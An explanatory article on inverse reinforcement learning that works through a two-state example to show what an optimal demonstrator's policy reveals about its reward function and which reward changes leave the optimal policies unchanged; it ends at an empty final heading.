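# What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward function, and what it leaves open, in inverse reinforcement learning

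## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine in a known environment. A reward function assigns a number to each step a decision-maker takes, with higher numbers for better steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) connects IRL to the study of revealed preferences in psychology and economics. Biologists have used IRL to understand animal behaviour, and engineers use it when a task is too complicated to write a good reward function by hand.

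The main difficulty is that one act can have many reasons. Somebody who cycles to work every morning may like the exercise or hate the crowded train, and watching the same ride for another year will not show which. The reason starts to matter when the bicycle breaks, because a person who likes the exercise will walk and a person who hates the train will call a taxi.

### Markov decision processes

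Work on IRL usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the situations the decision-maker can be in, and a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$. The dynamics $\tau$ give the probability $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A start distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$.

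The remaining component is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number strictly between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, so a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as $\gamma^3$ today. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a small discount factor favours immediate rewards, and that any factor below 1 keeps the total finite even if the process never ends.

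A policy $\pi$ is a rule for behaving: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Following a policy produces an endless sequence of states and actions, and the return of that sequence is its discounted total reward,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Chance can enter through the start, the dynamics or the policy itself, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average of $G$ over everything that might happen:

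$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G].$$

The policy order is the ranking of all policies, good and bad, by this number: $\pi_1$ stands above $\pi_2$ exactly when $J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$.

A very small MDP illustrates how these concepts relate. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5, and the process starts in A or B with equal probability. The reward function R1 gives 0 for staying at A, 1 for moving from A to B, 2 for staying at B and 0 for moving from B to A. The four deterministic policies are SS, SM, MS and MM, where the first letter gives the action at A and the second the action at B. For example, MS moves at A and stays at B.

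### Values, optimal actions and shortfalls

The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The related quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')].$$

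Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the same quantities under the best possible behaviour. The best return from a state comes from choosing the best action now and continuing in the best way afterwards. The Bellman optimality equation puts that sentence into symbols:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')].$$

$V^*$ appears on both sides, so this is a system of equations, one for each state. It has exactly one solution. Substituting two different guesses for $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the guesses did, so repeated substitution moves every guess towards the same answer.

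An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^*$. For the rest, the natural question is how much they cost. The shortfall of action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected return that the decision-maker loses by taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards:

$$\text{shortfall}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. Papers usually write it with the opposite sign and call it the optimal advantage.

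Under R1, the largest reward is the 2 for staying at B, so the best choice from B is to stay for ever, and $V^*(B) = 2 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 + \dots = 4$. Moving from A earns 1 immediately plus half of the 4 available at B, for a total of 3. Staying at A for ever earns 0, and staying for a while before moving only delays the 3. So $V^*(A) = 3$, and the only optimal policy is MS. Each wrong action earns 0 and puts the decision-maker at A for the next step, where the best continuation is worth 3, or 1.5 after discounting.

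| State | Action | Reward under R1 | $Q^*$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | move | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | stay | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | move | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal only if all its actions, in every state, are optimal, which is stricter than requiring the highest expected return. Suppose the process always began at B. SS would then have a return of 4, just like MS, because it never leaves B. SS would still not be optimal under the strict definition, because its choice at A is a mistake, even though that mistake would never reduce its return.

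With the even start, the four policies have the following values.

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Expected return $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| SS | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| MM | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| SM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only MM's value needs a calculation. Its value from A is 1 plus half its value from B, and its value from B is half its value from A, which gives 4/3 and 2/3. The policy order under R1 is therefore MS, SS, MM, SM. Part of that order depends on where the process begins. If it always began at A, MM would earn 4/3 and SS would earn 0, so MM would rank above SS. Gammelli and colleagues avoid this dependence by calling one policy at least as good as another only when its value is no lower in any state. Under this definition, many pairs of policies have no ranking, including SS and MM.

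Shortfalls and the policy order are closely connected. A policy's expected return falls below the optimum by the sum of the shortfalls it incurs along the way, each discounted by the time at which it occurs:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \text{shortfall}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

SS, for instance, starts at A half the time and then falls short by 1.5 at every step, a discounted total of 3. Weighted by one half, this is 1.5, the gap between 3.5 and 2. MM falls short only at B, by 2.5 on every second step. Its discounted total, averaged over the two starts, is 2.5, the gap between 3.5 and 1.

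### Running the problem backwards

In IRL, a demonstrator computes a policy from a reward that the learner does not know. The learner sees the policy and must return a reward as similar as possible to the original. In the basic version, the learner also knows the dynamics, the start distribution and the discount factor. To infer the reward from the policy, the learner must assume how the demonstrator derived the policy from the reward. This assumption is called the behavioural model. The simplest is the optimality model, in which the demonstrator takes only optimal actions; other models allow for noise and mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still describes optimality as the typical assumption.

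The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), he observed then that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they set out to characterise all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They found that this set is large, called the problem "degeneracy", and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one reward from it. They also suggested that IRL could be used to learn a skill from an expert, which they called apprenticeship learning, or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

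A learner can try to copy a skill without inferring a reward function, by imitating the expert's actions state by state. This method is known as behaviour cloning. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the advantage of inferring a reward with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at intersections the expert never visited. If the robot instead infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has not seen. The reward is still only a means to driving well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

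When the aim is to learn what someone wants, the inferred reward is itself the result, and it has to be right about more than the best course of action. It also has to capture how bad each mistake would be, and which of two flawed plans the person would prefer when the ideal one is out of reach. Skalse and Abate likewise argue that whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones matters little for imitation but is crucial for understanding a person. In the two-state example, someone who knows R1 knows that SS is better than MM and by how much, which a learner who only has to reproduce MS never needs to know. The city robot is an intermediate case, because in unfamiliar streets it relies on the inferred reward where the expert gave no guidance.

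If the more demanding use worked, it could draw on a large supply of data. Skalse's essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that IRL can learn from ordinary behaviour, which is far more plentiful than the explicit human judgements that other reward-learning methods need.

### What unlimited data can show

More demonstrations help a learner that has seen too few choices, but more demonstrations of the same kind cannot help it distinguish between rewards that lead to exactly the same behaviour. Partial identifiability, or ambiguity, means that even unlimited data narrow the reward to a set of functions rather than a single one. Researchers study it by assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's complete policy and asking what remains undetermined about the reward. This is a mild assumption in the two-state example, where a learner who knows that the demonstrator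 follows a fixed deterministic policy can learn all of MS by observing one action at A and one at B. Sampling error can only add uncertainty, so whatever remains undetermined when the policy is fully known also remains undetermined for every algorithm that uses the same data and the same behavioural model.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this idea by treating a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns what the learner observes. If the true reward is $R$, a sensible learner with unlimited data ends up with some $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R)$, but it has no grounds for preferring one such reward to another. The function $f$ sorts all possible rewards into groups, and the learner can identify at most which group contains the true reward.

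Whether this matters depends on what the learner will do with the result. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns the thing the learner is after, such as an optimal policy or a ranking. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\text{ implies }\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ stand for any two rewards. One such pair is R1 from the example and the reward obtained by doubling every number in it. All values double, the shortfalls become 3 and 5, and MS remains the only optimal policy, so a learner who sees MS cannot tell the doubled reward from the original. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy in the same environment, but it does matter for estimating how much return a wrong move at B would lose, because 2.5 and 5 fit the evidence equally well. Doubling also preserves the policy order, so this pair cannot show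 whether seeing MS is enough to place SS above MM. That depends on which other rewards make MS optimal.

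## What the optimality model assumes about the demonstrator

Which other rewards explain MS depends on how we define optimal behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator always moves at A. The learner can conclude that moving is at least as good as staying. To conclude that moving is better, the learner must also assume that the demonstrator would sometimes have stayed if staying had been just as good. Researchers have worked both with and without this extra assumption, which changes how much a policy reveals about a reward.

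### One policy for each reward

Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies, so the model must specify a single policy for each possible reward. For R1 that policy must be MS, the only optimal one. If the reward for staying at A rises from 0 to 1.5 and the other three rewards stay the same, staying at A for ever earns 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + ... = 3, which equals the value of moving to B. Both actions at A are then optimal, and so is any mixture of them. This "tied reward" therefore has infinitely many optimal policies, one for each probability of moving at A.

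A reward can have several optimal policies, so the optimality model needs a way to choose among them. The usual models of noisy behaviour avoid this problem because their formulas produce exactly one policy for each reward. Skalse and Abate consider a model that returns the whole set of optimal policies, but they find it somewhat unsatisfactory, because the learner would have to observe every policy in the set while a demonstrator follows only one. They expect that in most cases it is enough to assume the demonstrator has some fixed way of choosing. How much the learner can infer then depends on how the demonstrator chooses.

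### At least as good as the alternatives

Under the weak reading of optimality, the demonstrator takes an optimal action in each state, but the learner doesn't know how it chooses when several actions are optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal in this sense. Their condition covers rewards that depend only on the state, so the demonstrator receives $R(s)$ in state $s$ whichever action it takes.

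Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the derivation from the Bellman equation. Renumber the actions so that the observed policy takes action $a_1$ in every state. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. The policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

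$$P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $V$ is the list of the policy's values, and $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every row. The values depend in turn on the reward, since $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving this equation gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and substituting the solution gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

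$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \neq a_1.$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $n(k-1)$ linear inequalities in the $n$ unknown rewards. The reward functions that satisfy all of them form the feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal, even if other policies are equally good.

In the two-state example, suppose that every step from A gives reward $r_A$ and every step from B gives reward $r_B$, whatever the action. From either state, MS leads to B and the unused action leads to A, so both inequalities reduce to $V(B) \geq V(A)$. Under MS, $V(B) = 2r_B$ and $V(A) = r_A + \tfrac{1}{2}V(B) = r_A + r_B$, so the difference is $r_B - r_A$. MS is therefore optimal whenever $r_B \geq r_A$, which holds for half of all possible pairs of rewards.

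R1 is not a reward of this kind, because it depends on the action, but the same comparison works. If the two actions that MS takes keep their R1 rewards, 1 for moving from A and 2 for staying at B, MS remains optimal as long as staying at A earns at most 1.5 and moving from B earns at most 2.5. The two unused actions earn 0 under R1, so each limit equals that action's shortfall, which is how much its reward can rise before it ties with the action MS takes. The tied reward lies on the limit for staying at A.

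The all-zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's inequality in every environment and for every policy, because multiplying any matrix by a list of zeros gives zeros. Under this reward, no action is better than another, so whatever the demonstrator does is optimal. More data therefore cannot remove the zero reward from the feasible set. A learner who saw MS, chose the zero reward and planned with it could end up with any policy, including SM, which earns 0 under R1, while MS earns 3.5. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing one reward from the set.

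The weak reading also makes partial identifiability harder to analyse mathematically. The analysis sorts rewards into groups whose members the data cannot tell apart, and Skalse and colleagues point out that the weak reading does not lend itself to such a sorting. R1 and the zero reward can both produce MS. The zero reward can also produce SM, the only optimal policy under the reversal of R1, in which every number changes sign. No policy is optimal under both R1 and its reversal, so they must be in different groups, but the zero reward would have to share a group with each.

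### Strictly better than the alternatives

Skalse and colleagues avoid these difficulties with a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator's optimal policy is maximally supportive. Such a policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. A learner who knows this can also learn from the actions the demonstrator never takes. These must be strictly worse than the optimal ones, because the demonstrator would sometimes take them if they were optimal. The actions the demonstrator takes in each state are therefore exactly the optimal ones.

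On this strong reading, the condition $r_B \geq r_A$ becomes $r_B > r_A$. A demonstrator who always moves at A cannot have the tied reward, because with that reward they would sometimes stay. The zero reward makes every action optimal, so it fits only a demonstrator who uses every action in every state. For that demonstrator it is a sensible conclusion, since the behaviour gives no evidence that any action is better than another. If the demonstrator is deterministic, with one fixed action per state, the learner can conclude that the true reward produces no ties for the best action.

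With limited data, the learner can mistake a rare action for an unused one. An action that the demonstrator takes on one in a hundred visits to a state, on average, has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first hundred visits. Unlimited data would remove this problem, but not the problem of a demonstrator who never uses some of the optimal actions.

Suppose the learner sees the demonstrator move on 70% of visits to A and stay on 30%. Under the optimality model, both actions must be optimal, because the demonstrator would never take the worse one. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's policy may depend on the reward only through the set of optimal actions in each state, so the exact proportions give no further information about the reward.

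This assumption rules out a demonstrator that encodes the rewards in its action probabilities. Under the tied reward, any probability of moving at A is optimal. Because that probability can have infinitely many decimal places, a demonstrator could interleave the digits of all four rewards in it and still act optimally. Any change to a reward that kept the tie would then change the policy, so the data would formally identify such a reward completely. This holds even if the learner doesn't know the encoding, because the definition counts two rewards as distinguishable whenever they lead to different data.

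*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes an optimal policy only by the set of actions it uses in each state. It ignores how often the policy chooses each of several equally good actions, because we wouldn't normally expect those proportions to reveal anything about the reward. Under the usual models of a noisy demonstrator, however, how often the demonstrator chooses an action does reflect how good that action is.

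### Other ways of breaking ties

A demonstrator could also follow a fixed rule that uses only some of the optimal actions, such as taking the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. This rule gives one policy for each reward, so it is a valid behavioural model. Suppose the learner knows the rule and sees MS. The demonstrator stays at B, although "move" comes before "stay", so moving from B must be worse. The demonstrator moves at A, which the rule requires both when moving is better and when the two actions tie. R1 and the tied reward therefore both produce MS, but SS is optimal only under the tied reward. If the true reward is R1 and the learner settles on the tied reward, the learner may choose SS and earn 2 instead of 3.5.

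Skalse and Abate (2024) state that under every rule except "use all optimal actions", some pair of rewards produces the same observed actions but has different sets of optimal policies.

To construct a pair of rewards of the kind the theorem describes, start with a reward for which the demonstrator omits at least one optimal action, and slightly lower the rewards of all the omitted optimal actions. The value of each state does not change, because the actions the demonstrator uses still achieve it, but now only those actions are optimal. If the demonstrator still uses all of them, the old and new rewards produce the same behaviour but have different optimal policies. If the demonstrator now omits some of them, lower their rewards too, and repeat. Each round removes at least one optimal action, and every state must keep one, so the process ends. The last two rewards are the required pair.

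The strong reading is the only way of breaking ties that lets one observed policy always determine the whole set of optimal policies. The exact description of which reward changes leave the optimal policies unchanged depends on this reading.

### Optimal in every state or only from the start

Inferring that an action is optimal because the demonstrator takes it also requires the strict definition of an optimal policy, under which the policy must act optimally in every state. A policy that only maximises expected return may take any action in states it has no chance of visiting.

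Skalse and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that maximises expected return, but in their proof they infer the optimal actions in every state from the policy, which is valid only under the stricter definition. When the process always starts at B, a demonstrator with reward R1 who cares only about the return may follow SS. A learner who assumed that every choice in SS was optimal would conclude that staying at A is better than moving, when moving is better under R1.

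The two-state example is equally likely to start in either state, so a mistake in either one lowers the return, and the two definitions agree. They can differ only when the policy specifies actions for states it never reaches. A learner who only watches the demonstrator act would never see those actions, and so would have less information but would not draw this false conclusion.

### Would a real demonstrator use every optimal action?

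A woman walks to work through a grid of streets, three blocks east and three blocks north. If only distance matters to her, she has 20 equally good routes, and at most corners both directions are optimal. On the strong reading, she should sometimes take each of the 20 routes. A real commuter is more likely to settle on one route and keep to it. The learner would then conclude that she considers the other streets worse.

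Ties between actions are common in tasks where only the length of a route counts, or only whether the task gets done. The rewards that researchers write down are often of this kind, and so are many of the goals people have. Somebody laying a table can put down the fork or the knife first with the same result, and habit is a more natural way to break such a tie than deliberate variety. One could defend the strong reading by arguing that ties are rare, but that argument treats rewards as arbitrary numbers, so that two actions would have exactly equal values only by coincidence. In the two-state example, staying at A has to earn exactly 1.5 for a tie, and 1.49 would break it.

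Skalse and colleagues accept that the assumption may be demanding, but reply that the error is mild if the aim is to find an optimal policy. The learner wrongly rules out some optimal actions, but the learnt reward will not make any suboptimal action optimal. A robot that plans with the reward inferred from the commuter will take her route, which is as short as any other. In the two-state example, suppose the tied reward is the true one and the demonstrator moves at A out of habit. The learner sees MS and may infer R1. The best policy under R1 is MS, which also earns the maximum of 3.5 under the tied reward.

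The reply is convincing for that purpose, and it gives the strong reading an odd advantage. The weak reading is more likely to be true, since it holds for any demonstrator who acts optimally in every state, but it allows the learner to choose the zero reward and then do anything. The strong reading may be false, but even then, planning with the reward learned under it is safe as long as the environment stays the same.

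It is much less convincing when the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants. A learner who infers R1 believes that SS earns 1.5 less than MS, although the two policies earn the same under the tied reward. The commuter would appear to dislike streets she has no feelings about. Skalse and Abate (2023) require the learnt reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and a reward with this error fails that test.

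Skalse and Abate mention that a learner could see more than one of the optimal policies if its data came from multiple agents. If many commuters make the same journey and each has settled on a different route, together they may use all 20, even though none of them varies from day to day. But the learner has to assume that they all have the same reward. If some of them walk along the northern streets because they like the shops there, the learner will wrongly conclude that every commuter values the routes equally.

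## Which changes of reward leave the optimal policies unchanged

A demonstrator who uses every optimal action and no others shows the learner which actions are optimal in each state. Everything else about the reward remains open. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly how much that is. Let $R$ be one reward function and $R'$ another. For given dynamics and a given discount factor, the change from $R$ to $R'$ is an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function $\Psi$ (psi), which assigns a number to each state, such that

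$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')] \;\leq\; \Psi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $R$.

The left-hand side is a score for taking action $a$ once in $s$. It is the expected reward under $R'$ plus $\Psi(s')$, discounted by one step, where $s'$ is the state the decision-maker lands in. This looks like $Q^*$ with $\Psi$ in place of the optimal values, but $\Psi$ can be any function that meets the conditions, even if it is not the value of anything.

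The inequality makes $\Psi$ an upper bound on the scores. This condition is weak on its own, because a large enough constant satisfies it for any reward. In the two-state example with reward R1, the constant 4 works because staying and moving score 2 and 3 at A, and 4 and 2 at B. Kim and colleagues rely on a standard result that the optimal value function is the lowest such bound, so it can be found by linear programming, which means minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

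The equality condition is much stricter. The constant 4 fails it because moving is optimal at A, but no action there scores 4. If $\Psi(A)$ drops to 3 and $\Psi(B)$ stays at 4, moving at A scores 3, staying at B scores 4, and the other two actions score 1.5. Equality then holds for the actions of MS and no others. The numbers 3 and 4 are also the optimal values under R1, and the proof below shows why they must be.

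The definition depends on the old reward $R$ only through its set of optimal actions, so the size of the reward values does not matter. The definition also does not depend on the start distribution, because an optimal policy here must act optimally in every state.

### Why the definition covers every such change

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other. A maximally supportive optimal policy therefore determines the reward only up to these transformations.

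Suppose first that a suitable $\Psi$ exists. Every state has at least one optimal action under $R$, since there are finitely many actions. So in every state at least one action scores exactly $\Psi(s)$, and no action scores more. The highest score in each state is therefore $\Psi(s)$ itself:

$$\Psi(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')].$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation for $R'$, whose only solution is the optimal value function of $R'$, written $V'^*$. Any $\Psi$ that meets the definition's conditions must therefore equal $V'^*$, and each action's score is then its $Q^*$ under $R'$. An action is optimal under $R'$ exactly when its score equals $V'^*(s)$. By the definition, the actions with this score are those that are optimal under $R$, so the two rewards have the same optimal actions.

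For the converse, suppose that $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal actions, and take $\Psi = V'^*$. By the Bellman equation for $R'$, no action scores more than $V'^*(s)$, and the actions that score exactly $V'^*(s)$ are the optimal ones under $R'$. These are also optimal under $R$, so $V'^*$ meets every condition in the definition. $\Psi$ has to be the value function of $R'$, but one line of the published proof omits the prime and writes $V^*$, although the conclusion correctly uses $V'^*$.

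$R$ and $R'$ have different roles in the definition, but the theorem implies that their relation is symmetric. Going back from $R'$ to $R$ only requires changing $\Psi$ to the optimal value function of $R$. The transformations therefore sort all rewards into separate groups, one for each possible pattern of optimal actions, which would not be possible under the weak reading of optimality.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to the set of all optimal policies. Two rewards give the same set of optimal policies exactly when they give the same observed policy. The data therefore narrow down the reward exactly as far as a learner needs to act optimally in the same environment.

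### A recipe for the rewards that fit

Since $\Psi$ is the new optimal value function, the gap between the two sides of the inequality is the action's shortfall under $R'$. Write $\delta(s,a)$ for this gap and rearrange:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = \Psi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\Psi(s') - \delta(s,a).$$

To construct a reward with given optimal actions from this equation, we can choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, and set $\delta$ to zero for the actions that should be optimal and to any positive number for each of the others. The equation then gives the expected reward of every action. By the theorem, a reward built this way has the intended optimal actions. Every reward with those optimal actions can be built this way, by using its own optimal values as $\Psi$ and its own shortfalls as $\delta$.

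Suppose the learner has seen MS in the two-state example. Choose $\Psi(A) = 10$ and $\Psi(B) = -2$, with a shortfall of 0.1 for staying at A and 3 for moving from B. Call the resulting reward R2.

| State | Action | Next state | $\Psi(s) - 0.5\,\Psi(s') - \delta(s,a)$ | R2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 10 − 5 − 0.1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| A | move | B | 10 + 1 − 0 | 11 | 1 |
| B | stay | B | −2 + 1 − 0 | −1 | 2 |
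| B | move | A | −2 − 5 − 3 | −10 | 0 |

A direct calculation confirms that MS is still the only optimal policy. Staying at B for ever earns −1 at every step, a discounted total of −2. Moving from A earns 11 and then half of −2, a total of 10. Staying at A once before moving gives 4.9 + 5 = 9.9, and staying there for ever gives 9.8. Moving from B earns −10 and then half of 10, a total of −5, which is less than the −2 from staying.

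R1 and R2 describe people with very different preferences. Someone with R1 would rather start at B, which is worth 4 to them, than at A, which is worth 3. Someone with R2 would much rather start at A. Both leave A at once and never return, but the second person leaves for a one-time reward of 11 and stays at B only because going back carries a large penalty. Because $\Psi$ can be any function, the policy MS alone cannot show which state the demonstrator prefers.

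The recipe depends on the dynamics. Suppose moving from A failed 20% of the time and left the decision-maker at A. The average of $\Psi$ after moving would then be 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, and the recipe would give an expected reward of 9.8 for moving instead of 11. The reward could be 9.8 for both outcomes, or higher for one and lower for the other, as long as its expected value is 9.8.

Whether a change of reward preserves the optimal policy can also depend on the discount factor. The change from R1 to R2 preserves it at 0.5 but not at 0.51. At 0.51, staying at A forever under R2 is worth 4.9/0.49 = 10, while moving to B and staying there is worth only 9.96, so the optimal policy is SS. Under R1 it is still MS.

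### How large the class is

The recipe has one free number for each state and one for each suboptimal action. If the optimal policy is unique, every state has one optimal action and $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ suboptimal ones, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. The total is

$$|\mathcal{S}| + |\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1) = |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|,$$

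which is also the number of expected rewards that the learner wants to know. Seeing the policy therefore doesn't fix any of these numbers or tie them to one another by an equation. It only yields inequalities, because the shortfalls have to be positive.

In the two-state example there are four rewards and two such inequalities. Write $r_{AS}$ and $r_{AM}$ for the rewards of staying and moving at A, and $r_{BS}$ and $r_{BM}$ for those at B. MS is worth $2r_{BS}$ from B and $r_{AM} + r_{BS}$ from A, and comparing each unused action with these values shows that MS is the only optimal policy exactly when

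$$2r_{AS} < r_{AM} + r_{BS} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2r_{BM} < 3r_{BS} - r_{AM}.$$

R1 satisfies them comfortably, with 0 < 3 and 0 < 5. R2 only just satisfies the first, with 9.8 < 10.

The rewards that satisfy both inequalities form an open convex cone. They form a cone because multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number doesn't affect either inequality. The cone is open because any small enough change to a reward in it preserves both inequalities. For example, MS remains the only optimal policy if each of R1's four numbers changes by less than 0.75, even all at once. The cone is convex because any weighted average of two rewards in it also satisfies both inequalities. The average of R1 and R2 is 2.45, 6, 0.5 and −5, and its shortfalls, 0.8 and 2.75, are halfway between theirs.

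Kim and colleagues use occupancies to explain the shape of the cone. A policy's occupancy is the share of its discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair. For MS with the even start, the shares are 0.25 for moving at A, 0.75 for staying at B and zero for the rest. The sum of the rewards weighted by these shares is the expected return times $1-\gamma$. Under R1 this is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, half of 3.5. The occupancies of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and if the policies reach every state, its corners are the occupancies of the deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is the one at the corner farthest in that direction. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner farthest, so each corner is the farthest point for a cone of directions.

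Ties reduce the dimension of the set of rewards that share the same optimal actions, because each extra optimal action forces one shortfall to be zero. Under the tied reward, which gives 1.5 for staying at A, the first inequality becomes an equation, so this set has three dimensions instead of four. Under the zero reward, all four actions are optimal, and only the two values of $\Psi$ remain free. A maximally supportive demonstrator therefore narrows down the reward more when it uses more actions, and least when it is deterministic.

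A set with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume. Rewards with more than one optimal policy form such a set, so Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ignore them when computing volumes. This reasoning makes precise the argument that ties are rare, but it has the same weakness, because a reward such as the commuter's lies in the part of the space that has no volume.

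### When shortfalls may be zero

To cover the weak reading of optimality, the recipe needs only one change, which is to allow shortfalls of zero for unused actions. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derived this version before Skalse and colleagues published theirs. For rewards that depend on the state and the action, they show that a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if there are a function $V$ and non-negative numbers $\zeta(s,a)$ such that

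$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi(a \mid s) > 0, \\ \zeta(s,a) & \text{if } \pi(a \mid s) = 0. \end{cases}$$

This expression gives the feasible set in closed form. Here too, $V$ is the policy's value function, and $\zeta$ is the amount by which each unused action's value falls short of $V$. If the policy is deterministic and $\zeta$ is strictly positive for every unused action, that policy is the only optimal one.

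Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the corresponding formula for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Values and shortfalls may then differ from step to step, and the value after the last step is zero.

For a deterministic policy such as MS, the feasible set is the open cone together with its boundary, so both "less than" signs become "at most". The boundary includes the tied reward and the zero reward but adds no volume.

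The strong reading excludes the zero reward but allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. With $\Psi = 0$ and both shortfalls equal to 0.001, the recipe gives a reward of 0 for the two actions of MS and −0.001 for the other two. An exact planner will recover MS from this reward. A planner that stops once it is within 0.01 of the best return could stop at any of the four policies, because even SM's return is only 0.002 below the best.

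Restricting the form of the reward shrinks the set much more. If the reward depends only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's analysis, the recipe must give the same reward for both actions in a state, so the shortfalls can no longer be chosen freely. In the two-state example, they are positive only if B is worth more than A, so we can conclude that a demonstrator who follows MS prefers to be at B. Without this restriction, R2 ruled out that conclusion. The policy is the same as before, so the additional knowledge comes entirely from the assumption about the reward.

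Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also makes the feasible set more sensitive to errors in the estimated dynamics. In the 2023 paper, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove that if the reward is unrestricted, a small error in the dynamics changes the feasible set only slightly. For state-only rewards, they give an example in which an arbitrarily small error changes the set by a fixed amount. The expert chooses an action because it leads to the better of two states slightly more often than the alternative does. If the learner's estimates reverse that small difference, the learner has to conclude that the other state is at least as good. With an unrestricted reward, the learner could instead explain the choice by slightly changing the reward for the action itself.

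### Does the theorem only restate the question?

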